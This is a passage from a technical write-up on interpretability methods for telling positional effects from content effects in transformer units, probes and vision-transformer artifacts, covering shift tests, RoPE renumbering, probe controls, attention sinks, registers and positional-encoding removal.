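Song and Zhong's split into averages also works for a single unit. Suppose a researcher records a unit's activation at three positions in three kinds of text:

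| Text | Position 5 | Position 50 | Position 500 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Code | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Recipes | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Mean | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The position means differ from the overall mean of 5 by 4, 0 and −4. Each covers three texts, so position accounts for 3 × (16 + 0 + 16) = 96 units of squared variation. The text means differ from 5 by 0, −1 and 1, which adds 3 × (0 + 1 + 1) = 6. No variation is left over, because moving from one position to the next lowers the activation by 4 in every text. Position therefore accounts for 96 of the 102 units, or 94 per cent. For a neuron that is either on or off, the mutual information between firing and position similarly measures how strongly the two are related.

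Position's share depends on which positions and texts the researcher chose. If the researcher used only the news row, position would account for everything. If the activation falls in a straight line between positions 50 and 500, sampling the same unit at positions 450 and 500 would reduce position's share to about 7 per cent.

### Position or the start of a document?

Even a share of 94 per cent doesn't establish that the unit follows position. All three texts begin at the start of the window, so a token's position is also its distance from the start of the document. A "start of document" feature that fades with that distance would produce the same table, and so would a feature for introductory wording if each text became less introductory as it went on.

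To separate these explanations, the researcher has to move the text. The next table gives the activation each explanation predicts for a token in the news article, assuming a special marker comes before each document.

| Input | Follows position | Follows distance from the marker | Follows introductory wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth token of the article, on its own | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Same token at position 500, after neutral text with no new marker | 1 | 1 | 9 |
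| Same token at position 500, after another document and a new marker | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 500th token of the article, moved to position 5 by cutting the text before it | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Putting another document with its own start marker before the original separates the effect of a token's position in the window from the effect of being near the start of a document. The token moves later in the window but stays the same distance from its own document's marker. This works as long as the software neither restarts the position numbers nor blocks attention between documents. Inserting neutral text after the marker doesn't separate the two effects, because it moves the token away from both the marker and the start of the window.

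A model may also recognise a new document mainly from its content rather than from the marker. The paragraph latent in Gemma 2 did not respond to line breaks inserted only for formatting, which suggests that this can happen. Placing a marker in the middle of an article would test it.

### Why renumbering a RoPE model changes nothing

It would be easier to leave out the extra text and simply add 495 to every position number. In GPT-2, this gives every token a different position vector. In a RoPE model, it has no effect, because attention scores depend on the positions *m* and *n* only through their difference, and adding *k* to both leaves that unchanged:

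(m + k) − (n + k) = m − n

Every attention score in the first layer stays the same, and so does the layer's output, so each later layer also receives the same input as before and produces the same output. Kasa and colleagues prove this for encodings that depend only on distance, including ALiBi, provided that padding stays masked and nothing else depends on the position number. A unit that fires only on the first 20 tokens would therefore not change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it ignores position.

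Real preceding tokens make a difference because later tokens can attend to them, so the softmax divides attention among more tokens. If a head gives every visible token equal weight, the fifth token's attention weights are each 1/5, and they stay at 1/5 if its position is renumbered as 500. Adding 495 real tokens before it lowers each weight to 1/500.

In models with learned position vectors, renumbering is still useful because it separates the position number from the amount of preceding text. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) calls this renumbering a phase shift. The researchers tested whether models still preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones after a shift, and every model except RoBERTa did much worse. In GPT-2, more than 70 per cent of the sentences had their lowest perplexity with no shift.

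A unit may therefore change because the shift disrupts the whole model. Checking how much the model's predictions worsen would help reveal this. Sinha and colleagues got better results when the special token at the start kept its original position number. Shifting only the other tokens in this way can affect a RoPE model, because it increases their distance from the start token.

### Choosing the text to put in front

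Filler used to shift a text's position should go after the BOS token, because putting it before would also change which tokens act as attention sinks. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the BOS token to position 8 in Llama-3.2-1B, counting from zero, it received up to 92 per cent of a head's attention. The token now in first place still received up to 59 per cent.

The filler also has to be long enough, because a unit that fires on the first 20 tokens may still fire on a token that has moved only 10 places. In the RoPE models that Ruscio and colleagues studied, most of the absolute position information in the attention scores was in the first 25 tokens, so moving a token from position 200 to 300 is a weaker test than moving it from 5 to 105. Using several fillers of the same length but with different content will show whether the unit responds to the filler's subject.

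A single repeated token is a poor test input. If every token is identical and there is no start marker, an attention head averages identical value vectors, so its output is the same at every position. *StableMask* (2024) tested this with sequences made mostly or entirely of zeros. A RoPE model scored only 25.3, 24.7 and 43.1 per cent on three tasks that required absolute position.

### Replacing the words

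The reverse test keeps the positions and replaces the words. On random tokens, a purely positional unit should have roughly the same activation at each position, while a content unit should lose its pattern. However, random tokens are unlike anything in the training data, so a unit that requires both an early position and a sensible sentence would stop firing and look like a content feature. Shuffling the words of a real text is a milder change, but a unit that detects topic may still fire. Passages from the middle of other documents avoid both problems.

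The first token should stay the same across test inputs, because changing it can affect activations much later in the text. Ruscio and colleagues gave Qwen2.5, which does not add a BOS token, 300 prompts that differed only in their first token. In two attention heads, the identity of that token explained 91 and 86 per cent of the variance along the main direction of the head's output at position 64.

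BOS tokens need the same care. Replacing the BOS token with an uncommon word nearly removed the attention sink in Llama-3.2-1B, but Peng and colleagues found that the larger Llama-3.1-8B kept most of its sinks without a BOS token.

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) tests attention heads by swapping two blocks of text and checking whether attention stays in the same place or moves with the words. A head's positional score is the cosine similarity between its pair of average weights on the two blocks before and after the swap. Its symbolic score is the similarity between the new pair and the original pair reversed. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 both before and after the swap, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.47. If they become 0.2 and 0.8, the two scores are reversed.

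A head that gives both blocks equal weight gets 1 on both scores, so a high positional score means little without the symbolic score. Urrutia and colleagues similarly prove, for attention logits, that a head can be close to both purely positional and purely symbolic only if its attention is nearly uniform.

When the test was applied to Gemma 2 2B with a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, attention heads in early layers were mostly positional and those in late layers were more symbolic, but the balance changed depending on which list position the question asked about. One prompt is therefore not enough to classify a head. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) averages the scores over a set of inputs.

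### Matching probes by position

A probe can't exploit position if every position has the same proportion of each label. But balancing the labels usually means discarding examples, which can itself lower accuracy. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained probes to detect when a model had learned something. To account for the discarded examples, it compared probes trained on balanced data with probes trained on randomly reduced data. When it balanced seven statistics of the model's output, the two sets of probes differed at only two of the last ten tokens.

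If balancing isn't practical, control probes can show how much position contributes. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied single activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They then trained probes to predict from each activation whether the resulting answer was correct. Early activations led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe might succeed by detecting position.

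One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising positions. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between activation and label. The table gives the average score over 25 tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
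|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

On average, position seems to explain only a small part of the probes' success, but on a causal-judgement task, Qwen's probe scored 0.524, slightly below the random-label control. The controls count positions from the start of the reasoning, so token 100 may be near the answer in one example and in the middle of another. A probe could therefore still do well despite these controls by detecting nearness to the answer.

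*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) divided each reasoning text into 50 equal parts and trained a classifier to predict the type of a reasoning step using only its relative position, meaning which part it was in. Position helped, especially for final answers, but probes on the activations predicted every type of step better in all three models.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and Miehling, 2026) tested whether probes could find the step at which a model's reasoning went wrong. No single probe in the study located that step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the reasoning.

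Some researchers remove the effect of length statistically. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a count of hedging words such as "maybe" predicted whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct with a score of 0.807. Adjusting for output length lowered the score to 0.474. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) removed the effects of response length and other format features from activations, and probe accuracy fell from 100 per cent to chance. It removed these features together, so the drop can't be attributed to length alone.

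Adjusting for length can mislead if length varies with something else. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) studied a score from attention heads thought to reflect social bias. Across all the data, the score had a correlation of −0.758 with response length, so it looked like a length detector. But the data came from several prompts that produced answers of very different lengths. Among the shortest answers, length explained only 1 per cent of the variance, while the score's correlation with unfair answers was 0.69. Adjusting the combined data for length could have removed real differences between the prompts. Comparing examples from the same prompt is safer.

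Probes for relations between words also need examples matched by the distance between those words. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of syntax probes depended strongly on the number of words between a subject and its verb.

Researchers can also train a probe on tokens 1 to 100 and test it on tokens 200 to 300. If the labels are balanced and the probe succeeds, that is good evidence that it does not depend on particular positions. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may represent the same property differently later in the text, as Othello-GPT does with disc colours on odd and even moves. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends testing one fixed direction under all conditions and reporting its results beside those of probes retrained for each condition. If the fixed direction fails at late positions but a retrained probe succeeds, the model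 still represents the information there in another form.

### Changing position and content separately

Song and Zhong's averages also suggest a way to intervene. To change only the positional part of the activation at token 5, a researcher can replace it with the average for position 500:

h′ = h(c, 5) − pos(5) + pos(500)

A researcher can change only the content by copying in the whole activation from another text at position 5. Changing only the position, in an earlier layer, should lower the value of the unit in the worked example from 9 to about 1 if the unit follows position, but make little difference if it follows wording. To find out whether the model uses the unit, the researcher has to change the unit itself and check a prediction made in advance.

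The separation is imperfect because pos(5) may include content typical of openings. The altered token will also be inconsistent with its neighbours, whose activations still reflect their old positions. *Shifting Mechanisms* avoids the averages by using pairs of prompts in which retrieval by place and retrieval by object give different answers.

An intervention needs to be compared with a random one of the same size. When Ruscio and colleagues switched off the 52 heads in Llama-3.2-1B that attended most to the first token, their measure of absolute position fell by 8 per cent. Switching off 52 random heads lowered it by 17 per cent. Without that comparison, the 8 per cent drop might have looked like evidence that the chosen heads were important. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* likewise compared its steering direction with 20 random ones and found no significant difference.

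### Deciding on a label

A unit is a content feature if its response moves with the words, disappears when other words replace them, and still distinguishes between texts at the same position. It is positional if its response stays at the same positions across different kinds of text. If the response moves with a document marker, the label should name the point from which position is measured, for example "distance from the start of the document".

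If both position and content matter, the unit is mixed, and its label should name both. Their effects may add up, or they may depend on each other, as in a detector of capital letters that works only in the first 20 tokens. If they depend on each other, the variance calculation leaves a remainder that the separate effects of position and content don't explain. Any cut-off for calling a mixed unit positional would be arbitrary, so it is more informative to report the percentage of variance that position explains.

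Conflicting results may also mean that a unit depends on both position and content. If a unit stops firing when its text moves to a later position, and also when random words replace the text, it probably needs both an early position and real language to fire.

### What a paper should report

Recent proposals for standard controls mostly concern probes. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, for example, recommends removing format effects and comparing against random directions. To let readers check for positional artifacts more generally, a paper should report:

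- the window length, where documents begin, any start markers or padding, and how the software numbers positions
- mean activation by position for several kinds of text, with the first token shown separately
- position's share of the variation, with the positions and texts used to calculate it
- the filler and the distance in any shift test
- for a probe, the score of a baseline that uses only position or length
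- for an intervention, the effect of a random change of the same size
- the number of shuffles or simulations behind each p-value

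## What happens when the positional part is removed?

Once a test has traced a pattern to position, the next step is to remove the pattern. Researchers have tried this most often in vision transformers, where the artifacts are visible. A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and processes them as a sequence. Most designs add a class token, which collects information about the whole image. Every patch can attend to every other patch.

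To see what the model has computed, researchers colour each square of the grid by some property of its final vector, such as the vector's length. On a good map, a dog stands out from the grass. Many maps also have bright specks or a faint grid pattern that match nothing in the picture.

### Giving the specks somewhere else to go

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced the specks in Meta's DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, to a few very long vectors. Most patch vectors had a length below 100, but 2.37 per cent were above 150. These long vectors first stood out around layer 15 of 40, and they usually occurred on patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background. Linear probes on single patches showed what the long vectors contained:

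| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | Patch with a long vector |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's place in the grid | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Main object in the image (ImageNet) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The long vectors carry less information about their own position and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses patches with little content of their own to store information about the whole image. Deleting the long vectors would therefore delete some of that information.

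Instead, they trained new models with a few extra learnable tokens, called registers, which the model discards at the output. The long vectors disappeared from the patches. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent, and its score on a method for finding objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4. OpenCLIP's object-finding score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, even though the long vectors were gone.

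A later paper, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), shows how to move the long vectors without retraining the model. It identifies a small set of neurons that create them. Activating those neurons in an extra token added to the trained model moves the long vectors from the image to that token.

Registers can introduce their own positional effect. *ViT-5* (2026) uses four registers and RoPE. It rotates the registers as well as the patches, because the similarity between an unrotated register and a patch depends on how far RoPE has rotated the patch.

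### A pattern that stays in place

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, attributed the faint grid to the position vectors that these models add to each patch at the input. When they gave DINOv2 an input of zeros, so that patches differed only in their position vectors, the output had much the same pattern as for a photograph. In video, the pattern stayed in roughly the same place while the scene changed, and a DINOv2 model trained without position vectors did not have it.

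They split the model's output for an image *x* into three parts:

output(x) ≈ f(x) + g(position) + h(x, position)

Here *f* is the content, *g* is a pattern common to all views of the image, and *h* covers interactions between the two. To separate them, Yang and colleagues ran the model on many crops and flips of the same image. A dog's ear moves to a different patch in each crop, while *g* stays in place. They then trained a single transformer block on 10,000 cleaned examples to make the same separation in one step.

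Cleaning raised DINOv2's score for labelling the pixels of everyday photographs from 83.6 to 84.8, and its object-finding score from 30.8 to 58.0. Part of the benefit comes from combining many views of the image, which alone raised the score in a simpler pixel-labelling test from 65.4 to 67.8. Separating out the fixed pattern raised it to 70.8. But cleaning lowered one measure of depth accuracy for the model DeiT-III from 72.2 to 71.4 per cent.

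### Disagreement about the cause

Position vectors do not explain every artifact. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, found that the assumption that artifacts follow a fixed pattern suits DINOv2 but not CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. On eight pixel-labelling tests, Yang and colleagues' denoiser lowered the average score of one CLIP-based method from 32.2 to 31.0, while Chen and colleagues' method, which adds registers to a trained model, reached 41.9. On DINOv2, the denoiser did slightly better than the registers at labelling everyday photographs.

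Chen and colleagues also trained registers in a copy of CLIP to reproduce cleaned outputs, with the position vectors either fixed or free to change. Letting the vectors change helped less as the number of registers grew. They take this as evidence that position vectors cannot fully explain the artifacts, but it is indirect, because the experiment measures what it takes to repair the output rather than what caused the pattern.

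Some of the disagreement comes from using "artifact" for different things. The long vectors occur wherever an image is plain, while the grid stays in the same place across images. Some artifacts don't involve long vectors at all. Chen and colleagues found that the odd patches in two versions of CLIP had shorter vectors than their surroundings. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found patches in one DINOv2 model that attracted unusual attention without having long vectors. They also found long vectors in small models, although Darcet and colleagues had linked them to large models.

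The causes are hard to separate in plain areas of an image. In *ElasticDino*, Mizrahi, Zaretzky and colleagues (2026) measured where the entries of DINOv2's vectors change sharply from patch to patch. In plain areas, these changes correlated more across entries (0.29) than with the image (0.11), so something other than visible content is shaping them. The cause could be the position vectors, which are the only input that varies there, or the stored information about the whole image.

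### Replacing the positional encoding in DINO

Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, tried to remove the positional information itself. They work with microscope images of materials, which often look much the same throughout, so a feature that changes from left to right is misleading. To measure the problem, they trained a linear probe on about 2.5 per cent of an image's patches to predict their horizontal and vertical coordinates, then tested it on the rest. The table gives R² averaged over 100 microscope images. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than always guessing the average coordinate.

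| Model | R² for position |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.86 |
| DINOv2, four most positional entries set to zero | 0.84 |
| DINOv2 with Yang and colleagues' denoiser | 0.80 |
| DINOv2 retrained with ALiBi | −0.06 |
| DINOv3 | 0.97 |
| DINOv3 retrained with ALiBi | −0.31 |

The denoiser removes much of the visible pattern but leaves most of the positional information that a linear probe can use. Setting the worst entries to zero does even less. A researcher who trains a probe on features cleaned in either way still has to control for position.

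DINOv3 had the highest score even though it uses RoPE, which adds nothing to the patch vectors. Its entries became more positional with depth. The type of encoding does not determine the score by itself, because EVA02 also uses RoPE and scored only 0.09. The training task probably matters, because CLIP and most of the other models trained with labels or captions also scored low.

For the retrained versions, Pawlowsky and colleagues removed the original encoding and added ALiBi's distance penalty to every attention layer. They then trained the model to reproduce its original outputs, with the four most positional entries set to zero. The bias came back in a control that used a sinusoidal encoding instead of ALiBi, so retraining and zeroing alone are not enough to remove it.

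They also measured distance as though opposite edges of the image were joined. Otherwise a patch's average distance from the others would reveal its position, because corner patches are further from the rest than central ones. This wrapping may account for part of the improvement.

The retrained DINOv2 did about as well as the original on three standard pixel-labelling tests. It did visibly better on microscope images of battery materials, where a classifier using the original features missed some classes in the centre or at the bottom of the image.

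The change had drawbacks. When Pawlowsky and colleagues enlarged a photograph of a dog from 518 to 1,246 pixels, the original models still gave the patches of the head similar vectors, but in the ALiBi version the vectors followed local colour and texture. A version with no positional encoding did even worse. ALiBi also more than tripled the memory needed for a large image, from 240 to 765 megabytes.

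Mizrahi and colleagues warn that removing position entirely severely reduces a model's ability to relate objects to one another, but they give no measurement. The enlarged dog example supports their warning. On the standard tests, however, even the version without any encoding scored close to the original. Those tests may contain few cases where position matters, and Pawlowsky and colleagues note that position can be useful for layered materials.

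### Keeping position in its own entries

Word order matters too much in a text model to discard, but a designer can keep position separate from meaning. Lequeu and colleagues did this in their small BERT-type model, which predicts missing words without using its positional entries.

The separated model preserved more information about position in the deeper layers. In the fifth of six layers, a linear probe for position explained 92 per cent of the variance, compared with 82 per cent in the ordinary model with learned position vectors. In the ordinary model's last layer, it explained no more than about a third. A probe for which sentence or paragraph a token belonged to gave similar results in the fifth layer, with 88 per cent in the separated model and 79 per cent in the ordinary one.

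Lequeu and colleagues attribute the loss of position in the last layer to the training task. When they let the separated model use its positional entries to predict words, position faded from its last layer as well. A probe on the last layer of an ordinary model could therefore wrongly suggest that the model had never tracked position. In the standard separated model, nothing in training affects the positional entries after the last layer, so their survival there does not show that the model needs them.

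The attention heads provide better evidence of what the model uses. Lequeu and colleagues removed each kind of information from the attention scores in turn and measured how much each head's attention changed. Only 9 of the 36 heads relied mainly on meaning, and the positional entries strongly affected the other 27.

Separation did not harm the model's general performance. The model scored 0.78 on a standard set of language tasks, compared with 0.79 for the models with RoPE or learned position vectors. In probes for 65 linguistic properties, it had the best score on 42, including ties. Its average for syntax was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for a RoPE model with the same number of entries. The gains are modest and come from a small model, but they are evidence against the idea that position and meaning have to share the same entries.

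### Weakening the attention sink

Similarly, a designer can train a model that does not need an attention sink, or a researcher can remove the sink from a finished model.

The first option seems safe. The gated models that Peng and colleagues trained, which have almost no sinks, matched their forced-sink models to within 0.05 percentage points at all three learning rates, and both kinds beat the standard model by about two points. Peng and colleagues argue that models with a higher share of sink heads perform better, but their standard model does not fit this well. Raising its learning rate from 0.0004 to 0.0005 cut its share of sink heads from 68 to 33 per cent, while accuracy rose from 53.4 to 54.0 per cent.

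Removing the sink from a finished model is riskier. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports an experiment on Qwen3-4B, in which massive activations appear at the first token in layer 7. From that layer on, the researchers zeroed some of the first token's entries just before each attention block, starting with the entries that the model's normalisation step weights most heavily. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of knowledge and reasoning.

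| Entries set to zero | Masked only after fine-tuning | Masked during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| 10% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| 70% | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| All | 37.9% | 62.2% |

Removing the whole positional part lowered the finished model's score by more than 26 points, but most of the loss disappeared when the model could adapt during fine-tuning. The harm therefore comes largely from removing something the other weights depend on. Recovery was still incomplete, as full masking during fine-tuning reduced accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 20.3 to 14.6 per cent.

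The benefit of partial masking is much less certain than the harm of full masking, because the gain was about half a point and the researchers tried several settings. Masking random entries or those with the largest activations substantially reduced performance. Full masking removes all the information that later tokens could get from the first token, so the 26-point loss does not measure the effect of the sink alone.

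When Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token from Mistral-7B's input, the sink disappeared too, and the model's average prediction error fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. In Llama-3.1-8B, which kept most of its sink without the BOS token, the error rose from 2.66 to 2.79. The texts had at most 64 tokens, and Mistral may depend more on its sink in longer texts.

### Leaving special tokens out

A simpler fix is to leave the model unchanged and drop the problematic tokens from the analysis. Simon and Zou (2024) did this in *InterPLM* when they trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. They excluded the class token at the start of each sequence and the end token. This prevents a few unusual vectors from dominating training, and it makes sense for a study of individual amino acids.

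Excluding tokens means that the autoencoder reveals nothing about them. Simon and Zou acknowledge that they leave open what the class token encodes, although other researchers have found it useful as a summary of the whole protein. In a language model, excluding the first token would hide how it becomes an attention sink, and so part of the reason many heads are inactive on a given text.

Excluding tokens from the evaluation can also make a reconstruction score misleading. Suppose an autoencoder reproduces tokens 2 to 100 of a text perfectly but returns zero for the first token. If the evaluation leaves out the first token, the measured error is zero. But if a researcher replaces all 100 activations with the autoencoder's output, the first token's massive activations vanish and predictions throughout the text may suffer. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the original activation at every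 excluded token, as long as they report doing so. A separate score for those tokens would show how well the autoencoder reconstructs them.

Deciding which tokens to exclude can be difficult because the unusual vectors are not always first in the sequence. In DINOv2, the long vectors can be anywhere in the image, so a researcher would have to exclude patches by vector length. Excluding long vectors would miss CLIP's artifacts, which have short vectors.

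### Cleaning the analysis or changing the model

Subtracting each position's average from saved activations changes only the researcher's copy, so the model still computes with the positional signal. The researcher can compare results with and without the subtraction. It may also remove content that tends to appear at a particular position, such as the sky at the top of many photographs. It can also leave some positional information behind, as the probe on the denoised DINOv2 features showed.

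Training with registers, ALiBi or gated attention produces a different model. Clean attention maps from a DINOv2 trained with registers do not show that the original DINOv2 attends to the same things. The specks in the original's maps may be part of how it classifies the image, so an explanation of the original model has to account for them too.

For someone who only wants to use the features, whether to remove position depends on the task. Pawlowsky and colleagues had good reason to remove it, because in their microscope images it could only mislead a classifier. In a street scene, position could help because the road is usually at the bottom.
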